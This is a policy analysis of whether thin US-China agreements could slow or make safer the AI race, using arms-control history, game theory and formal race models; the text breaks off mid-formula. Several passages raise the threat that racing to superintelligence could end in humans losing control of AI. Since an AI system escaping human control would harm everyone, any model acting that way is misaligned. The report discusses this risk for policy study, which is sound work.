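# Can Imperfect Agreements Slow an AI Race Between the United States and China?

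## What racing, slowing and partial agreement mean

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). American critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to rivals as a reason not to slow down. But after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. Whether such a thin understanding could slow the competition or make it safer depends partly on what counts as slowing, and partly on what the two countries would have done without any agreement.

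Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. The US administration prefers to call AI technology "super intelligence", or SI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), so a presidential remark about SI may not be about superintelligence in the stricter sense. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI.

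### When competition becomes a race

A race is a competition in which each side speeds up, or takes fewer precautions, because of what it expects the other to do. One test is whether a side would still do so if it knew for certain that the other was about to slow down. A government that waives a safety test for fear of coming second would no longer have a reason to waive it, so it is racing. If a company is improving its model because customers will pay for a better one, it would continue, which makes this ordinary commercial competition. Both motives are usually present in the same laboratory, so heavy spending on AI is poor evidence of a race.

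Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that it is already racing.

That warning describes a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate limits on weapons, gives the classic case. A state buys offensive weapons to defend itself, its neighbour feels threatened, and the resulting arms race leaves both less secure, even if neither wants a war. The usual remedy is to limit only offensive weapons. It fits AI badly, because a model that can find flaws in its owner's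 software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's software.

An AI race also differs from a build-up of finished weapons. Missiles can be counted, so negotiators can cap their number. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and tests of what a model can do are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. One more missile adds a little to an arsenal, whereas AI that helps to build its own successors might turn a small lead into a decisive one. A missile does no harm until someone fires it, but Rendall and colleagues argue that developing superintelligence could itself end in humans losing control of it, which would be disastrous for both the winner and the loser. Since developing powerful AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, a race puts pressure on both sides to neglect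 the precautions that would prevent this.

### Four meanings of slowing

Slowing an AI race most literally means that the best models improve less in a year than they otherwise would have. Many people who want a slower race would settle for more precaution at each step. Developers would test for longer, or hold a model back until its safeguards work, and capability might still reach the same point some months later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged releases take time. On that view, more precaution normally also slows capability gains a little.

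Diplomats and soldiers often aim instead to reduce the risk of a crisis or misreading. The two countries keep competing, but each is less likely to mistake an accident or an exercise for an attack. Lastly, slowing can mean that advanced models, chips or methods reach third countries and private groups later, or never.

An agreement may achieve only one of these aims. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said after Shenzhen that both presidents agreed on human involvement in any major military operation. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. If both armed forces honour the rule on human involvement, the risk of accidental war falls while laboratories train the next model at full speed. The aims can also conflict. If the two governments jointly keep frontier AI from everyone else, they have fewer rivals to fear,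 but whichever of them comes first gains more. By making the competition less frightening, a hotline might make leaders more willing to compete.

### Five ways of being partial

Rivals can reach agreements while remaining rivals. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls this the most generally accepted definition. It includes disarmament, but also rules on where troops may move and measures against accidental war.

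A partial agreement leaves part of the competition untouched because it is limited in subject, membership, verification, legal force or duration. The examples in the table are invented.

| Limited in | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Both countries ban AI that launches nuclear weapons | All other military and civilian AI |
| Members | The United States and China cap their largest training runs | Developers in every other country |
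| Checking | Each government declares its large data centres, without inspections | Whatever a government leaves off its list |
| Legal force | Two presidents issue a joint statement on safety testing | The freedom of either successor to drop it |
| Duration | Both sides pause the training of larger models for twelve months | Everything from the thirteenth month on |

Real agreements tend to be partial in several of these ways at once, even those their supporters remember as great successes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole category of missiles, but *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that it covered only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and only two countries.

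Displacement is the shift of competition from what an agreement limits to what it doesn't. For instance, if two countries capped the compute used to train a model, their engineers might put more effort into better training methods, and part of the race would then have moved from compute to methods.

### Which game the two sides are in

Whether a thin agreement can have any effect depends on why the parties are racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers two simple patterns. In both, neither country knows the other's choice when it decides whether to restrain itself or race. The numbers in each cell are invented and show the outcome's value first to the United States, then to China.

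In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point in either case. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

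A stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. Each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to restrain itself, and racing if it does not, so some writers prefer to call the game a trust dilemma. The first game becomes a stag hunt if a single payoff changes and racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, for example because the winner runs a serious risk of losing control of what it has built.

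| Stag hunt | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country's best reply to restraint is restraint, and its best reply to racing is racing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. Washington's better choice depends on how likely it thinks Chinese restraint is. If it gives Chinese restraint a probability of *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. An agreement that did nothing except raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would reverse the American choice, because restraint would go from worse than racing (1.2 against 1.4) to better (1.8 against 1.6).

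The same reassurance does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. That is one point more than restraint at every level of trust. To help, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for example by making a violation so quick to detect and so harmful to the violator that racing alone no longer brings 4. So a vague statement or a weakly checked promise might help a lot in a stag hunt but very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

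Scholars disagree about which of the two fits superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues for the trust dilemma. If building superintelligence carries a real chance of starting a war, producing AI that nobody controls or upsetting a country's own political system, the United States and China would both prefer that neither built it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the answer depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefits of winning. When states are nearly level and expect that harm to be relatively small, racing is the model's only stable outcome.

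They also stress that states act on the cost as they perceive it, so the outcome depends heavily on beliefs. One government with the payoffs in the first table is enough to spoil a stag hunt, because it will race whatever the other does, and the other's best reply is to race too. A government that expects to win might also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and it would then have no reason to sign a mutual limit and keep it. The security dilemma makes matters worse even where both sides would accept restraint, since each may mistake the other's defensive preparations for a sprint and lower its estimate of *p*.

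### Cheating and the right comparison

Verification means gathering evidence about whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Governments worry most about breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to win a decisive lead before the other side can respond. The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before it succeeds. If a decisive violation would take two years and inspectors would notice it within six months, the other country would have at least eighteen months to catch up, and fairly loose checking may be enough. If the violation would take only six weeks, the same inspectors would be of little use because they might not notice it until it had succeeded.

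More intrusive checking makes inspectors more likely to catch a violation and helps them catch it sooner, as Vaynman explains. But information that proves compliance can also help a rival attack or overtake. This is the transparency-security trade-off. In 1988 George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded of the Soviet Union against the effect on American security. Similarly, an inspector who confirms what model a data centre is training might learn how to copy it.

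Perfect compliance is seldom achievable, and some violations will escape notice, so governments usually have to choose between an imperfect agreement and the competition that would continue without it. Suppose that without an agreement each country would carry out ten dangerous training runs a year. They agree to a limit of two each, and one of them secretly carries out five. Despite the violation, the total drops from twenty runs to seven. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the violator gained from the three extra runs. If they gave it a decisive lead, the country that complied would have been better off with no agreement.

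An agreement is therefore not always better than none. Vaynman notes that an arrangement too weak to detect cheating, or one that exposes a country's vulnerabilities, may leave states worse off than unrestrained competition would. An older objection is that partial measures are missed opportunities to deal with the whole problem. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, those who want arms control to stabilise the military balance tend to take this view, while advocates of disarmament often welcome partial measures as steps towards their goal. The objection seems strong only where a fuller agreement was within reach, or where the partial one made a fuller one harder to get.

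Three questions put this comparison to work on any agreement, whether it limits battleships, germ weapons or AI.

1. Did the limited activity slow? The baseline is what the parties would have done anyway. Some scholars hold that arms control merely reflects what powerful states already want, and where they are right the activity may fall without the agreement deserving any credit.
2. Did competition move elsewhere? Displacement can cancel a gain, or leave most of it standing if the new field of competition is less dangerous than the old one.
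3. What else was gained? Officials may come to know whom to telephone in a crisis, or learn something about the other side's forces, or win a few months for safety research. Losses belong in the same account, among them false confidence and the secrets that inspectors carry home. So does one-sided advantage, because states often use arms talks to pursue competitive aims of their own.

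## Why the United States and China are racing, on the record

How much an agreement could slow the race depends on each side's mix of motives, because an agreement can ease the fear of a rival but not the wish for new medicines or more customers. The public record is the best evidence of those motives, but politicians exaggerate, companies want light regulation, and both governments keep some programmes secret. Budgets and rules deserve more weight than speeches because they are harder to fake.

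### What Washington wants to win

The fullest American statement of the reasons for racing is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which begins by announcing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the first paragraph, the White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The economic benefits include new materials, drugs and sources of energy. On the military side, the pages on export controls treat compute as a source of new capabilities that adversaries should not have. The plan also appeals to prestige by comparing the AI race to the space race, which Americans remember as a victory.

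Fear of Chinese control is a separate motive. The White House wants allies to build on American chips and models so that they do not depend on a rival's. It also wants to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set technical standards, and to have government testers check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Chinese restraint would weaken this motive and the military one, but it would do little to reduce the hope of new drugs.

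The plan's main remedy is to remove regulation, but it also provides for research into controlling AI and for testing frontier models for national security risks. Although the plan treats the American lead as a goal, it also gives that lead as one reason for testing, because dangers found in the most advanced American models are likely to appear later in adversaries' models.

In September 2026 a reporter in Ireland asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). By November he had softened a little, saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says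 AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Trump is giving China's position as his reason for taking fewer precautions, which is racing in the strict sense. The White House website now lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities.

### Speed without a foreign rival

American companies would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. The Stanford AI Index for 2026, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, and that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $520 billion more. Not all of that spending is for AI. These companies compete mainly with one another for the same customers, and a promise from Beijing would not change that.

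Trump has given a commercial reason for refusing to cooperate. He said that working with Xi Jinping on governing AI would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Companies also invoke national rivalry. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's collection of praise for its plan, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, commended the plan's mission to win the race by removing roadblocks. A company that wants fewer rules has reason to mention China whether or not it worries about China, so such endorsements are weak evidence of its motives.

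The profit motive does not rule out slowing down, though. The day before Trump spoke in Ireland, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed, ChinaTechNews.com reports. If they meant it, each may want to slow down but fear losing customers to the others. Washington could address that fear with a domestic rule binding all American developers. It would need Beijing's cooperation only to address the fear that such a rule would let Chinese developers overtake them.

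### What Beijing says and funds

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for AI to spread through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Their headline target is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The motive here is mainly economic and does not depend on what the United States does.

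Prestige and influence are more visible as motives in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025, three days after the American plan. It calls for cooperation on safety, a central role for the United Nations and help for developing countries in building their own AI capacity. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same time. China gives up little by making such proposals, and they appeal to countries that dislike depending on American technology, but China could want influence and also be sincere about safety.

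At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). China's account of the talks adds that the two could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes a post Trump wrote before the meeting, in which he said he wanted superintelligence left "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi's words suggest that Trump had overstated their agreement, although "human control" is vague enough to permit almost any model.

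China's military motive is also on record in its 2019 defence white paper, which describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. China fears American control at least as much as the United States fears Chinese control, because the United States can cut off China's access to the best chips and has done so. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China must rely on itself in AI. A state fund launched in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, supports the domestic chip industry.

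Private spending is far smaller in China than in the United States. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon's plan for 2026 alone is about four times as large, though Alibaba's pledge is nearly two years old.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The evidence that China is racing comes mostly from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AI matching human abilities was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A country interested only in putting AI to use would hardly need a model that large. The government's 2017 AI plan also aims to make China the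 world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a willingness to stay second.

China's official targets suggest that it is not racing to build superintelligence. The AI Plus guidelines measure success by adoption and set no date for superintelligence. Chinese developers also publish their best work. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as open-weight, so anyone may download the trained model. A government that expected AI to be a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let companies give it away. This fits Rendall and colleagues' doubts about such a race.

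China's emphasis on practical uses and its openness may reflect its current position rather than its goals. It is short of advanced chips, and a country that can't train the largest models has good reason to praise practical uses whatever it would prefer. Openness may help China win users while it is behind, and may end once it leads. A secret state programme would not show up in public documents. Still, the public record fits better with a state that puts wide use first and has ambitious companies than with a national sprint to superintelligence. If that is right, Chinese leaders would give up less by accepting a limit on the most dangerous models than American leaders tend to assume.

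Some American policymakers plan for the possibility that superintelligence is close. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, described to PBS a scenario in which AI improves itself, the first country to reach superintelligence keeps a lasting advantage, and the United States and China race to reach it. He presented this as one of several possible scenarios, but said that heads of major American laboratories believe it is the real one.

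### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. The newest model in the comparison dates from December 2025.

A later comparison by Epoch AI, from May 2026, sorts models by openness rather than nationality. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between the two countries may be narrower. But the same comparison puts the difference at eight index points. Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so eight points correspond to nearly seven months.

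So identical scores can yield a gap of four months or seven. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that scores rise in jumps as laboratories release new models, so a Chinese model's score seldom matches an American one exactly. Measuring from the nearest American model above or below it skews the gap one way or the other. The blogger prefers to draw smooth trend lines for both countries and measure the distance between them.

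The choice of test matters even more. The Stanford index found only a 2.7 per cent difference between the scores of the top American and Chinese models, Caixin Global reports, but a difference in scores is hard to convert into time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in May 2026 and found a lag of about eight months. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests. The commenter's less charitable reading was that American models do best on tests only the American government can run.

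Estimates of the gap can differ widely even for a single model, as they did for Kimi K3. Analysts quoted by Shen thought it could narrow the gap within weeks. Days later, British and American government testers gave it an overall score of 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software flaw. A model can evidently be far behind in a skill that armed forces care about even when it is close in general use.

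Four to eight months is therefore a fair summary of the overall gap between released models, though the gap is larger in some dangerous skills. None of these measures cover unreleased models, where the gap could be wider or narrower.

The compute gap looks much larger, but the evidence is older. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues added up the peak performance of the chips in every large AI computing cluster they could identify from public sources. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China about 15 per cent. But their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide clusters built with restricted chips. Both countries have also built much more capacity since. The shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes chips that its companies rent abroad.

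### What chip controls do to the race

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls slow only China and do not require its consent. In principle, they could make the race safer, because a larger lead gives the leader time to test its models before the follower catches up.

American policy on selling advanced chips to China has wavered. In November 2025 Trump said that no country except the United States would get the most advanced chips, according to Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview*. A month later he agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best, in return for a share of the revenue. Profit and the wish to keep China dependent on American suppliers can conflict with military caution.

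Chinese developers also got round the controls without smuggling, by renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. A new American rule targets this practice. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the détente between the two countries (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

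Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The actual delay may be shorter, because Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful and may keep part of its access through licences or suppliers that the rule misses. But if the estimate is roughly right, few proposed agreements would slow a leading Chinese developer as much.

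Chip controls also push China to find ways around them. Developers short of chips work harder on efficient training methods, or train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a technique called distillation. The Chinese government pays for domestic factories. These responses take time, so the controls may slow China for some years but make it harder to slow later. The controls also worsen the security dilemma. Washington describes them as defence, while The Business Times reports that Beijing objects to them as a constraint on its companies. A government's promise of mutual restraint is less convincing while it is tightening its rival's chip supply.

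Whether the controls make AI safer depends most on how the leading country uses the extra time. In August 2026, Trump said the United States led China "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. A month later he described the lead as something to protect and gave no sign of wanting to use any of it for precautions.

### The argument that restraint hands over the lead

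Supporters of speed rarely set out their argument in full. Assembled from their own words, it has four premises:

1. The first country to build very capable AI will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage.
2. If the United States slows down, China will not.
3. The American lead is small enough for a slowdown to use it up.
4. Coming second would be worse than the added danger of going fast.

The White House plan and Trump's remark in Ireland both assert the first premise. Its stronger version depends on Sullivan's scenario, in which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. Chinese developers have so far repeatedly matched American models within a year or so, which gives that version little support. But it concerns AI that does more of its own research than past models did, so the record of those models cannot refute it.

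In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defended the second premise by arguing that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody could enforce a halt. Trump gave a simpler reason, reported by Reuters, that China had no restrictions comparable to those Americans were discussing. That is wrong as a general description, because China has regulated public chatbots since 2023 and requires many providers to pass a security assessment. However, its rules deal more with content than with how capable a model may become. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to American restraint on frontier AI, because Washington has not tried it.

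Whether the third premise holds depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If the United States led by seven months and China kept its pace, a six-month pause would cut the lead to one month, while four extra weeks of safety testing would leave about six. The premise is therefore an argument against a long one-sided pause, but it gives little support to politicians who use it against regulation in general, because it hardly counts against modest precautions. It also assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on that of the United States. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, an American slowdown would give them less to copy.

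Amodei's main reason for the fourth premise is the danger that an autocracy with powerful AI could dominate its own people and other countries. Trump went further in Ireland, according to ChinaTechNews.com, suggesting that winning would itself help deal with the risks. That is true of risks from a hostile rival, but not of the loss of control that worries Rendall and colleagues, since a country that loses control of its own AI has not won anything. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how one weighs these two dangers.

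Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the United States should not make a long pause alone. The second premise counts against a limit that binds both countries only if China would cheat without anyone noticing in time. Amodei's essay also allows for some slowing. He wanted chip controls to hold back authoritarian states for a few years so that democracies could use the time to build AI more carefully. In September he called for the industry to slow down, which suggests that he no longer thought the rivalry was enough reason to continue at full speed.

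Critics object that each side uses the other as its excuse. The headline of an Associated Press story, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), adds that "they each see the other as the problem". American leaders point to Chinese ambition, Chinese officials point to American chip controls, and each can then quote the other's response as proof that it was right. This does not show that either is wrong, because a rival that really will not stop is a good reason to be careful about stopping. But both governments could be mistaken, in which case they are racing only because each underestimates the other's restraint. A conditional offer would help to tell these cases apart. A government that is really racing out of fear could promise to slow down if its rival also slowed down and accepted inspection, and it would give up nothing if the rival refused.

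## What models of races predict

A government that races only because it fears its rival could slow down if that fear eased. Its decision would depend on what it wants, what it knows about its rival, and how much safety it must give up to win. Researchers use mathematical models to work out what each side would do under given assumptions about these factors. The models are far simpler than the real governments, but researchers can change one assumption at a time and see how the outcome changes.

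### Safety as the price of speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model on which much later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, in four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses its safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
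4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To draw level, the follower has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it, where *s* is the leader's safety. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to undercut as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as saying that *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford this much safety and no more:

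leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1 and leaves a 90 per cent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the larger lead allows complete safety, but the smaller one still leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

In this formula, American chip controls widen the lead but may also raise enmity. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody can put the actual American lead into the formula, because its units are not months.

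A wide lead is not always reassuring either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Stafford and colleagues also found that a wider gap makes a race more dangerous when enmity is high, presumably because a side that dreads losing will take risks.

An agreement could make losing less bad without limiting AI at all. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by every competitor to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner donated half of those profits to causes that all the competitors valued as highly as their own profits, the effect would be the same as halving enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 could then double its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. Making the winner pay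 would be difficult, because a company might be powerful enough by then to obstruct the courts, and a country with superintelligence would be even harder to compel.

### When knowing the rival's position adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or each team knows every team's. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams.

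| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, may already be ahead, and then cutting corners on safety would gain it nothing. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks with safety, but a weak team usually loses, so its recklessness often does no harm. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, even two strong teams will cut corners if they are close. With the values in the first row, this happens in three out of four races.

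In the last row, capability matters less, so cutting corners helps a team more. Even the strongest team takes risks if it doesn't know how capable its rival is. Full knowledge reduces the danger because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to take fewer risks.

Adding teams also raises the danger when all teams have full information. With the values in the first row, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. If two governments stopped competing with each other but their companies kept racing, much of the danger would therefore remain.

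The effect of an agreement to share information depends largely on what the parties share. If the two governments tested each other's unreleased models, they might discover that they were level, which is the most dangerous finding in this model. They could share reports of accidents, or methods for making a model safer, without revealing who is ahead. The conditions in the safest column are unattainable in any case, because anyone can test the models that companies release. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement may need.

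### When luck decides part of the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They add a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The lead here is the difference between the two sides' scores after each score is reduced to account for that side's precautions. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, luck matters more and skipping precautions improves a side's chances only a little, so both sides take more care. The danger generally rises with *m*.

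Luck also changes the effect of information. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When *m* is 6, a rival with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time. At lower values luck matters more, so rivals who learn that they are close have less reason to sprint. The benefit of other rivals learning that they are far apart then outweighs the danger.

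Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an honest and believable Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up. That may be true of the first years, but the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance explains only part of the build-up.

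The paper's example of the opposite danger is the space race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed Washington that it was narrowly behind. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to run slowly, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

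Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures and researchers grow more certain of the remaining steps. If so, exchanging information could calm the two sides early on but provoke a sprint near the end. The two sides might want to give an information-sharing agreement an expiry date, or limit it to safety methods from the start.

Beliefs about decisiveness matter too, and the authors warn that hype can make a race more dangerous by persuading governments that transformative AI is close. In 2023 they gave large language models as an example, because experts thought transformative AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now because, according to Rendall and colleagues, many now expect AI that matches the best humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade.

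Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, but both countries train and release risky models all the time. When Emery-Xu and colleagues change the model to count the loser's safety as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. This strengthens the case for a rule that binds both countries, including the one behind.

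Rivals can also trade information. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by leaving it.

### When the competitors share the risk

A model in which developers choose their level of safety only once poorly describes a race that lasts for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers who choose how fast to advance while the level of capability that is safe rises over time. A disaster would hurt both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the developers can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Diplomacy is therefore difficult when a risk is serious for the world but seems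 small to the developers.

They find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the two developers to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge is dangerous, which comes from a single-choice model where a team can use what it learns only to decide how much safety to give up. Developers who choose repeatedly can also promise to stay slow as long as the other does, and they can keep such a promise only if they can see what the other is doing. How well and how quickly they must see it is a question of monitoring and breakout.

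In Gan's own illustrative model, three laboratories race from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common rule, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes to making AI more capable lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from another group's scenario, so the useful result is the direction and rough size of the change.

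In the model, a rule requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, five times the starting share, would cut the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories could still rush. When one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so restraint by one side still helps somewhat.

### How much trust restraint needs

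The stag hunt described earlier came with one set of invented payoffs and a trust threshold of one half. The general formula shows what an agreement would have to change. Let *a* be the value to a country of mutual restraint, *b* of racing alone, *c* of mutual racing and *d* of restraint alone. If the country thinks that its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then

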